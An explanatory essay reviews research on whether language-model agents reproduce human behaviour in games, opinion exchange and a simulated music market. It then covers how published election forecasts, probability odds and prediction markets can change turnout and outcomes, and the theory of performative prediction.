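Games are convenient for testing whether language models respond to others as people do, because the rules are simple and researchers already have results from human players. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

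In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, which is three steps of reasoning below 20. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. Most of the advanced models chose 20 or 19, while GPT-3.5's choices varied even more than people's. A player who trusted the simulation and expected an opponent to ask for 19 would ask for 18. If the opponent were a person who asked for 17, the player would earn 18 shekels but could have earned 36 by asking for 16.

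Most attempts to make the models play more like people failed. Step-by-step instructions and the demographic details of real people did not help, and models given sample answers mostly copied them. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the human answers to this game produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one, but this is weak evidence of how it would play a different game. When the rules changed so that the bonus also went to a player who asked for 20 while the other asked for 11, people chose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played as before.

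These models are now old, and results on famous games had been better, perhaps partly because the models had memorized those games. The models could reproduce the instructions of the beauty contest, a well-known guessing game, 75–100% of the time, but almost never those of the 11–20 game.

In repeated games, players also have to find an arrangement that both sides will keep. Suppose the Tenants' Party and the Greens can win a district only by backing the same candidate, and each prefers its own. Over several elections, they could take turns. Economists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and people who play it repeatedly tend to alternate. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option and did poorly against an opponent that alternated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated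 game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Whether a simulated alliance forms could therefore depend on which model the researcher uses.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies comparing models with people in strategic games. The models were usually fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could gain by changing only their own. For example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In this game, each player does at least as well by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

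Most kinds of game had exceptions. Models did worse than people at coordination, and Llama 3 cooperated less than other models in a long Prisoner's Dilemma. One study compared models with 88,595 people and found that the models' average behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random person. In auctions where nobody knew the item's true value, models overbid much as people do. Teo could rarely extract the size of the differences from the published abstracts, and two entries in the review's table had no human players.

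Models also don't always differ from people in the usual direction. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that models reproduce the textbook solution, while people deviate from it systematically. This fits results from the beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, and Teo cites first guesses of around 37 for people and 18 for leading models. But the proposal doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated nearly twice as often as people. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a model that cooperates more than people do is further from it. The second paper also cites evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contribute less to a common fund than other models do. A correction that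 makes players less generous could therefore bring one model closer to human behavior and move another further away.

### A realistic average from unrealistic players

A simulated group could still behave realistically if its members' errors offset one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people had already played on two networks, a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbors each and a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. Two neighbors earned 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. Each LLM agent saw its neighbors' last choices and earnings, then chose again. The researchers called the options green and brown to make the models less likely to recognize the game.

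The researchers tried nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates. They picked Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation rate on the grid was closest to the human one, so its success on the grid is partly a result of that choice. They also ran a version in which each player's neighbors changed at random every round. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

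| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbors | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbors | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbors | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The simulation reproduced the overall course of the game, in which cooperation fell early and then leveled off. It also reproduced the surprising human result that the two fixed networks had similar levels of cooperation. Its averages differed from the human averages by 4–9 points, which is respectable but not very close.

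The individual agents were much less realistic. In three of the four conditions, they were far too similar to one another. On the uneven network with fixed neighbors, the standard deviation was about right, but the human distribution was still closer to that of a population in which everyone cooperated at random with the same probability than to the agents' distribution.

The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last choice and the share of neighbors who had cooperated. For agents on the fixed grid that had just cooperated, this probability typically differed from that of people by about 40 percentage points. Those that had just defected responded to their neighbors' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced the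 40-point error to about 26 points.

The table also shows how the simulation responded to an intervention, if changing neighbors is treated as one. Among people, cooperation was about 8 points lower with changing neighbors on both networks. In the simulation, it was 5 points lower on the grid but 5 points higher on the uneven network. A planner who relied on the simulation might have changed neighbors on the uneven network to increase cooperation and reduced it instead. Yet the simulated average was most accurate for the uneven network with changing neighbors. The paper plots a single run of each condition, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but they support its warning that matching an aggregate is not enough for designing interventions.

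As with Granovetter's crowds, even a perfect model of each participant in the music market could predict only the probability that a song would win, not which song would win in a particular world.

### Agents that conform too much

Political simulations often let agents exchange opinions, so the results depend on how easily they change their minds. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated a human experiment with 12 open models. The human participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and then chose whom to follow. The researchers built 341 digital twins from participants' demographics and personality scores. They showed each twin what its human counterpart had seen in each of three rounds, which gave 1,023 comparisons.

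The twins' opinions were often wrong from the start. The best model's first ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the matching people, and for 10 of the 12 models the overall distribution of ratings differed significantly from the human one. With most models, the twins were also too easily swayed. Among people, the gap between a person's first rating and the average of the ratings they saw had a correlation of about 0.32 with how far the person moved. This correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for 8 of them. The twins did better at choosing whom to follow, and the average opinion of the people they chose closely tracked that of the people their human counterparts chose. But because the twins' own opinions were wrong, the gap between their opinions and those of the people they followed was larger than it was for real participants.

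Each twin in this study reacted to real people's ratings, and the researchers treated each round separately, so errors could not build up as they could in a longer simulation. Suppose real people move 10% of the way toward the group's average opinion in each round, while simulated people move 20%. After ten rounds, 35% of the original disagreement would remain among the real people but only 11% among the simulated ones. The average opinion would be the same in both groups, so a researcher who checked only the average would not notice that the simulation had removed too much disagreement.

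Hashemi and colleagues reran the music market with 13 models and let agents influence one another. For each model, they created one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents that could see earlier recommendations. Each agent chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Eight of the 16 worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended first.

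Without information about others, each model's choices were very stable, so random halves of the same population favored nearly the same songs. Once the agents could see earlier recommendations, the worlds diverged. Models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as the human participants. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average. Three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people with the sorted list.

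People also recovered from a misleading start better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 original human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The match improved in some model worlds and worsened in others, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero.

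Part of the difference may come from the design, since the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to pick exactly four songs. A reanalysis of the human data suggests another explanation. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they then downloaded them. Hashemi and colleagues think popularity influenced the models at both steps. If so, people could correct a misleading count by judging the songs for themselves, while the models would reinforce it. More capable models were less prone to herding, so this problem may shrink, although less herding did not guarantee recovery.

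### Validating a simulation

Simulations with many agents are harder to check than simulated surveys because there is more to get right. In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) describe six levels of complexity, from a single prompted model to a society of agents that adapt to one another, and call for validation protocols and standard measures. In practice, researchers compare simulations with a theory, aggregate data, the behavior of individuals, or the effects of a change.

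Comparing a simulation with a theory is the easiest check, since it needs no human data. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) put 100 agents on a grid, each with a taste in music, a political orientation and three other traits. Neighbors grew more alike, but the population settled into about 65 distinct cultures instead of one. A known theory of cultural change predicts this pattern. The simulation shows that such agents can produce it, but not that people would, and the models may be reproducing a theory described in their training data.

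When simulated agents depart from economic theory, that doesn't prove much about how well they predict people, because people often depart from it too. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 50 agents based on GPT-5 to forecast attendance at an event that was more valuable the more people came. Compared with the economic equilibrium, the agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, so they understated the effect of a price change. The study had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have come closer to the equilibrium.

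Aggregate data are a better standard, but many different sets of rules can produce the same aggregate. Suppose that 60% of the members of a tenants' union who paid their dues last month pay again this month, as do 20% of those who did not. If *s* is the share who paid last month, the share this month is 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which settles at one third. A researcher could adjust a simulation until it matches the union's accounts and still have the wrong rates. If 40% of the simulated members who paid last month pay again, and 30% of those who did not, the share is 0.4*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*), which also settles at one third.

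The union then offers a discount that makes people who paid last month 20 percentage points more likely to pay again. In reality, the repeat rate becomes 80% with a return rate of 20%, and the share who pay rises to 50%. In the simulation, the repeat rate becomes 60% with a return rate of 30%, and the share rises only to about 43%. The simulation predicts a gain of about 10 points instead of 17, even though it correctly predicts the discount's immediate effect on each payer. Researchers could detect the error by following individual members from one month to the next, but not by collecting more months of total dues at the old level, because any repeat rate *a* combined with a return rate of (1 − *a*)/2 gives a share of one third.

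Tracking individual behavior over time can reveal errors that an average or an opening move would hide. In Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5 models, groups of four played ten rounds of a game in which each token contributed to a common fund returned 0.4 tokens to every player. People typically contribute about half of their tokens at first, then less and less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. Adjusting the settings could make the spread of choices more like that of humans, but could not reproduce the way people learn from one another during the game.

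The most relevant test for political forecasting is to fit a simulation to one condition and then predict the results of another without using any data from it. The music market suits this test because its designers changed the display but kept the songs the same. Twelve of the 13 models passed a simple version of the test, in which the researchers did not first fit them to the human results from the grid. Sorting the list made outcomes more unpredictable for these models, as it had for people.

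A harder test would use *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment in which researchers showed participants the songs' true popularity rankings in reverse order. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the most appealing ones eventually recovered. A simulation adjusted to match the ordinary music market could still miss this recovery if its agents kept following the false rankings after people had stopped.

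## Forecasts that change the outcome once published

When people in the music market saw false popularity rankings, the rankings partly came true. A published election forecast could similarly draw voters to the leading candidate. It could also reduce the leader's vote if supporters decide they don't need to turn out.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made accurate economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarizes him as arguing that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. If the forecaster corrects for this reaction, people react to the corrected forecast instead, and the corrections seem never to end.

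### Forecasts that survive publication

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, showed that a forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let *v*(*f*) be the vote share a party gets if a forecaster publishes *f*. The forecast is correct if *v*(*f*) = *f*.

Suppose that 48% of voters would support the Tenants' Party if they expected an even race. Some voters like to back a winner, which is called a bandwagon effect, so each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the vote:

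*v*(*f*) = 48 + 0.2(*f* − 50)

If a forecaster publishes 48%, the party looks likely to lose and its vote falls to 47.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong. Publishing 47.5% would make the forecast exactly right, since 48 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 47.5.

The argument works for any response that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast. If the forecast is 100%, the result can't be higher. Somewhere in between, a result that never jumps has to equal the forecast. (Votes come in whole numbers, so no real response is perfectly continuous, but in an electorate of millions the steps are too small to matter.)

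More than one forecast may be correct. In the earlier example of a country where everyone privately opposes the government, a protest that people expect to attract a share *x* of the population attracts a share 2.5*x* − 0.25, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Forecasts of 0%, 16.7% and 100% would all come true if everyone believed them. A trusted forecaster who published one of them would therefore be choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

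### When no published forecast is correct

Now suppose that the Tenants' Party gets 49% of the vote if the published forecast puts it above 50%, because its supporters become complacent, and 51% otherwise. Any forecast above 50% will then be too high and any other forecast will be too low, so no published forecast can be correct.

The example is extreme because all the complacent voters react at exactly the same point. If complacency instead sets in gradually, so that the result falls steadily from 51% to 49% as the forecast rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, a forecast of 50% is correct. But the forecaster may not find it by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the result it would produce. A forecast of 49.8% would produce a result of 50.4%, a forecast of 50.4% would produce 49.2%, and a forecast of 49.2% would produce 51%. After that, the forecasts would alternate between 51% and 49% forever.

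Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) explains that their theorem only establishes that a correct forecast exists. The paper was a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had assumed that the theorem was about corrections that eventually settle down. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), however, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

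*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters who only need to be right on average don't need continuity if they choose partly at random among forecasts. In the example with the sudden jump, a forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 50.0% or 50.1%. The party would get 51% after the first forecast and 49% after the second. Over many elections, the forecasts would average 50.05% and the results 50%, although each forecast would miss by about a percentage point.

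Perdomo also shows how to learn such a forecasting rule from experience, without knowing in advance how people will respond. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. That is realistic for a website that makes thousands of predictions a day, but not for a forecaster of national elections.

### What a poll leaves out

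To calculate the correct forecast, the forecaster needs the whole response function *v*. A poll taken before publication measures it at only one point, the party's support when nobody has seen the forecast.

If voters expect an even race beforehand, the poll in the first example will find 48%. Many response functions are consistent with that figure, and the poll can't distinguish among them. If people believe the forecast only half as much, each one-point change in the forecast might move the vote by 0.1 points, and the correct published forecast would be 47.8%. If voters instead feel sorry for the party that is behind (an underdog effect), each one-point change might move the vote by −0.2 points, and the correct forecast would be 48.3%.

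Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that forecasters would have to know how much people will believe them. This is difficult, since one badly wrong forecast could change how much people believe them.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more hope for correct public forecasts in situations where people learn from their mistakes. Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and some do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people do the opposite, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how credible they are. If everyone imitates everyone else, the main obstacle is whether people believe the forecaster. But voters might be able to adjust their expectations only once every few years,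 whereas drivers can do so every day.

Records of past elections aren't enough to estimate how voters respond to forecasts either. Strong candidates get both high forecasts and many votes, so the two would rise together even if nobody read the forecasts. Estimating the response requires variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the candidates' strength, such as from an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different forecasts.

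### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when their models guide decisions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and distinguishes two goals for the people who make them.

Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that result from using model *θ*, and let Loss(*θ*, *D*) be the model's average error on data *D*. A model *θ*\* is stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces:

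Loss(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*)) for every *θ*

It is optimal if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would produce:

Loss(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) for every *θ*

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to elections. Suppose that the Tenants' Party has a 65% chance of winning each of its good districts if the published forecast is 50%. Each point above 50% in the published forecast raises the party's real chance by a quarter of a point, perhaps because donors and volunteers prefer likely winners. The table shows what happens in these districts.

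| Published chance | Real chance after publication | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.210 |

The 70% forecast is stable and states the party's chances correctly. The 80% forecast overstates them but gets the best Brier score, because publishing it makes the races more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for the Brier score would have a reason to exaggerate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this the difference between learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing it toward something easier to predict.

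Forecasters often respond to changing data by retraining their models. In the example, a forecaster who first publishes 65% observes a win rate of 68.75%. The forecaster publishes 68.75% next time, observes about 69.7%, and soon gets very close to 70%. Retraining therefore leads to the stable forecast rather than the one with the best score.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles on a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. *ε* measures how much the data change when the model changes, *γ* how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and *β* how much the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If the condition fails, retraining may go back and forth forever, as it would with the complacent voters. Their forecaster would alternate between 51%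 and 49% and miss by 2 points each time, while always publishing 50% would miss by only 1.

If people react only slightly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together under fairly standard assumptions about the loss. Otherwise they can be far apart, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasizes. Perdomo's later paper proves that a forecaster can pass every test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose donors follow a forecast so closely that a candidate's real chance of winning the nomination always equals the published one. A forecaster who always publishes 50% will be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Publishing 100% would also be perfectly calibrated, but with a Brier score of 0, the best possible.

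The basic theory assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. This seems doubtful for elections, where campaigns change and people remember earlier forecasts that were wrong.

### Probability forecasts and turnout

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on published election forecasts. They focus on forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning, which can look far more decisive than an expected vote share based on the same polls.

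In the first study, 4,151 members of Pew's American Trends Panel read about an invented US Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. The study randomly showed them a projection of that candidate's vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who saw a projected vote share of 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw an equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Some of the latter apparently mistook the chance of winning for a vote share. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of it, compared with 0.6% of those who saw only a vote share.

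Believing that a race is one-sided doesn't necessarily stop people from voting. About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever projection they had seen. But they didn't have to give anything up to say so in a survey, so the second study used a game with money.

The 1,171 players each started with $15 and played five rounds on randomly assigned teams. Voting for their own team cost $1. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, which the researchers had generated at random. Players voted less often when the chance of winning was further from 50%. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower on teams with a 70% chance than on teams with a 50% chance, and 6.9 points lower on teams with a 90% chance.

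Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of vote share, but the estimated effects per point were similar, at −0.17 for the chance of winning and −0.13 for vote share. The vote share estimate was much less precise because vote shares varied only between 40% and 60%, so the experiment doesn't establish that people ignore them. The experiment still suggests that probabilities discourage voting more than vote shares do in practice, because a modest lead in votes often becomes a very large lead in probability.

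It's harder to say whether such forecasts change who wins. In the game, players on the trailing team lost interest about as much as those on the leading team. If the Tenants' Party has 52,000 supporters and its rival has 48,000, and 5% of each group stays home, the Tenants' Party still gets 52% of the vote. If only the leading party's supporters become complacent, about 7.7% of them would have to stay home to produce a tie.

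Westwood and colleagues raise the possibility that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. Published estimates of her chances ranged from 70% to 99%, forecasting sites had mostly liberal audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected one side to win comfortably. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Pennsylvania by 0.7, so even a small difference in complacency could have mattered, but the game doesn't show that such a difference existed. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote, though they may also have differed from other people in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

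Field experiments have found mixed effects on turnout from telling people that a race is close. According to Westwood and colleagues, phone calls with this message raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect. People may not have read the postcards.

### Voting after the result is known

France provides a cleaner test from real elections. Until 2005, some or all voters in French Polynesia and France's Caribbean and South American territories voted in presidential elections after television had announced the result from mainland France. The mainland has about 96% of the population, and the early estimates were usually within a few tenths of a percentage point of the final result. A reform then moved voting in these territories to the preceding Saturday, before anyone could know the result.

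In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Morton, Muller and colleagues compared these territories with French territories farther east, which had always voted before the result was known. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. After accounting for the general rise in turnout, they estimated that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points.

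The estimate depends on five western territories and four eastern ones, and it varied from about 6 to 14 points when the researchers used more elections, included the mainland and allowed for different trends. The reform had no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own representatives and the local result was still open. This strongly supports the estimate, because turnout should have risen there too if people had just found Saturdays more convenient.

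Voters in these territories were also more likely to choose the expected winner when they knew the result. Some may have changed their minds, or the loser's supporters may have been more likely to stay home, which would also raise the winner's share.

The 11 points are probably close to the largest effect a forecast could have, since people who already know the winner have almost no chance of changing the result. In the second round of the 2017 presidential election, French voters could read exit polls on Belgian and Swiss websites before their own polling stations closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by about 3 to 4 points after publication.

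The American evidence is weaker. Television networks have sometimes announced a winner while people in western states were still voting. Morton and colleagues report that studies of the 1964 election found barely any effect on western turnout, and that studies of the 1980 election, when Jimmy Carter conceded before western polls closed, gave mixed results. Westwood and colleagues interpret the same literature as evidence of small but meaningful effects.

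### Bandwagons and underdogs

Effects on which candidate people choose are even less certain than effects on turnout. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, argue that bandwagon voters use popularity as a mental shortcut, while voters who move to the underdog are concerned about fairness. If both groups respond to the same poll, their shifts partly cancel out. The paper also notes that published findings differ on how strong either effect is.

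A US survey experiment by Besco (2016) found a bandwagon effect even among partisans, who were less likely to support a candidate far behind in the polls. The effect was especially strong among people who often discussed their vote with others. By contrast, Morton and colleagues describe a laboratory game by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey in which players whose turn to vote came late abstained more often but showed no sign of bandwagon or underdog voting.

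*On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout* looked for a similar effect in elections for US governor between 1990 and 2005. In closely divided electorates, but not in others, the party leading in the polls won by more than the polls had predicted. This could be because supporters turn out for a party they think will win, but polling errors could also produce the same pattern.

Party loyalty probably limits these effects. In *Stacking the Deck*, an older Harvard Crimson article, the political scientist Gary Orren said that polls have very limited bandwagon or underdog effects in general elections, and experts agreed that the effects tend to be stronger in primaries. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can switch between them without abandoning it. Morton and colleagues cite some evidence for this from California's 2008 presidential primary. Barack Obama, the front-runner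 at the time, did worse in precincts where everyone had to vote by mail than in precincts where people could vote later.

Strategic voting can look like a bandwagon too. The Green supporters who switch to the Tenants' Party because their own candidate can't win are following a forecast, but they haven't come to like the Tenants' Party any better.

### Prediction markets in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, many Americans were seeing forecasts from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders usually read a contract's price as the event's probability. Users of the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had staked more than $1.4 billion on the midterms by the day before the election, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*. CNN, CBS, Fox News's parent company and other news organizations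 had partnerships with the markets.

The most direct evidence on how voters respond is an experiment that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, published in October 2026. *Studie*, an article on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, describes the results. Nearly 2,000 people who said they were registered to vote judged invented candidates for Congress. They were 10 percentage points more likely to pick a candidate as the probable winner if Kalshi's odds were 67% instead of 50%, and 20 points more likely if the odds were 84%. Only 19% thought the markets were accurate. Warning people about the markets didn't reduce the effect.

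This shows that odds affect what people expect, even if they say they don't trust the odds, but it doesn't show that odds affect votes. Someone who expects a candidate to win may vote for that candidate, stay home, or do what they were going to do anyway.

Critics of the markets have also claimed that odds affect which candidates voters, donors and journalists consider electable. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability's report behind this claim. The report examined Kalshi's odds in 645 primaries on the day before voting and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than the odds implied. This finding is evidence of how accurate the odds were, but it doesn't show whether they influenced anyone. If voters had simply followed the markets, we would expect underdogs to do badly. In Florida, Angie Nixon won the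 Democratic primary for the US Senate by more than ten points after Kalshi's traders had given her a 5% chance.

Forecasts can also influence markets, which can then influence other decisions. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of an error in interpreting partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that during the same period, Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and US government bond yields rose by 2–4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts thought this was unlikely to be chance, because little else was happening. A campaign or donor who saw similar odds in the forecast and the market might have treated them as independent evidence, even though both reflected the same mistake.

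Someone might try to move the odds deliberately. Kalshi says that other buyers cancel out such attempts, which seems plausible for heavily traded races. However, KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (2026) reports that most of the money bet on congressional races was on a few contests, and that the top 1% of traders accounted for most of the volume. Moving the price in a race with few bettors should be much cheaper.

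The clearest effect of the odds so far has been on how some people react to a result. Traders had favored the Republican Spencer Pratt to reach the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. When he lost the primary in June, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*. Maryland's elections chief also worries that lopsided odds could lower turnout. That is consistent with the experiments on probability forecasts, but nobody has measured whether prediction markets have this effect.

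Evidence on campaigns and donors is thinner than evidence on voters. The blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper by the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who state that probabilistic forecasts influence campaign strategy. This is likely, since campaigns have to decide where to spend money, but the effect is hard to measure because campaigns also have their own polls. All these studies concern polls, statistical models or markets. No one has yet tested whether voters and donors respond the same way to a forecast from an AI system.

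### Private forecasts

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which they took to have no influence on events. But a private forecast can change the outcome if its user acts on it. Suppose that the Tenants' Party privately obtains a model's forecast that it will get 48% in a district. The party sends more canvassers there and wins with 51%. The forecast was wrong about the result, but the party may well have got 48% without the extra canvassers.

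This kind of response is easier to predict than a public one because the forecaster can talk with the party but not with millions of voters. The forecaster can ask the party what it would do with each possible forecast and then estimate the effect of that action. The party can also ask for two forecasts, one for each decision it might make.

A public forecast can also affect an outcome by influencing a single decision-maker. In October 2016, FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. Westwood and colleagues cite a later interview in which Comey said he felt a duty to do so because he was certain she would win. They also cite reporting that confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. If these accounts are right, that confidence may have affected the election through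 a few officials' decisions, even if it kept no voters home.

AI systems could make it harder to distinguish public forecasts from private ones. If a chatbot gives the same forecast to a million people in separate conversations, it has in effect published that forecast, though researchers and rival campaigns may not know what it was.

### When the effect is too small to matter

In most two-party general elections, a forecaster can probably ignore the effect of publication. With the bandwagon effect in the first example, publishing the uncorrected figure of 48% leads to an error of only 0.4 points. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that the typical error of late state-level polls is 3.5 points. The bandwagon error would be that large only if the party's support were 17.5 points away from 50%, and the winner would then be in little doubt.

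A bandwagon effect of this size also can't change the winner unless the forecast is badly wrong. The Tenants' Party would need a published forecast above 60% to turn its 48% into a majority. Ordinary polling errors are smaller than that, but a forecast of the probability of winning could mislead people by more. In Westwood and colleagues' first study, people who saw an 87% chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6%. If voters in the invented state wrongly expected the Tenants' Party to get 64.6%, its vote would rise to 50.9%.

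The effect also matters little if it reaches too few people. Knowing the result lowered turnout by 11 points in the French territories that voted after the mainland, but they had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so national turnout fell by less than 0.2 points. In most of those elections, voters in these territories could not have changed who won even if all of them had turned out.

Reflexivity matters much more when each person's choice depends heavily on what others will do, as in a primary with several similar candidates or, more extremely, a protest under a repressive government. In the earlier protest example, the tipping point lies between 15% and 20% expected turnout, so a forecast that was off by 5 points could prevent or start a revolution if people believed it.

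## The record in elections and forecasting tournaments

In the summer of 1988, Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by as much as 17 points in US presidential polls. Bush won in November by about 8 points. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable When Votes Are So Predictable?*, asked why polls moved so much when political scientists could often forecast the result to within a few points, months ahead, from facts such as the state of the economy and the president's popularity. They argued that many people answer early polls before they have thought much about the choice. During the campaign, they learn where the candidates stand and are reminded of their own interests and loyalties, and by election day most of them vote much as those interests and loyalties would have suggested from the start.

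A simulated sample that matched every voter's answer in the summer of 1988 would have shown Dukakis winning the presidential election, which he lost that November. Someone who knew nothing about individual voters could have made a better forecast from the economy and earlier elections. Forecasters using language models can likewise either add up simulated voters' answers or have a model reason about the outcome directly from polls, history and news.

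### Simulated voters in 2024

The startup Aaru forecast the 2024 presidential election by adding up simulated voters. *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (Mendoza, 2024) describes how Aaru created AI characters, gave each one news to suit its demographic profile, and asked how they would vote. The newsletter Silver Bulletin reports that on November 2 Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, and that on November 4 it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Donald Trump won all four states and the presidency.

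The forecast missed narrowly. Its Brier score was 0.255, compared with 0.232 for Silver Bulletin's own forecast of 48.2% on the same day and 0.25 for a coin toss. One election can't show which forecaster is better when the scores are this close. The wrong calls in four states may also come from one shared error.

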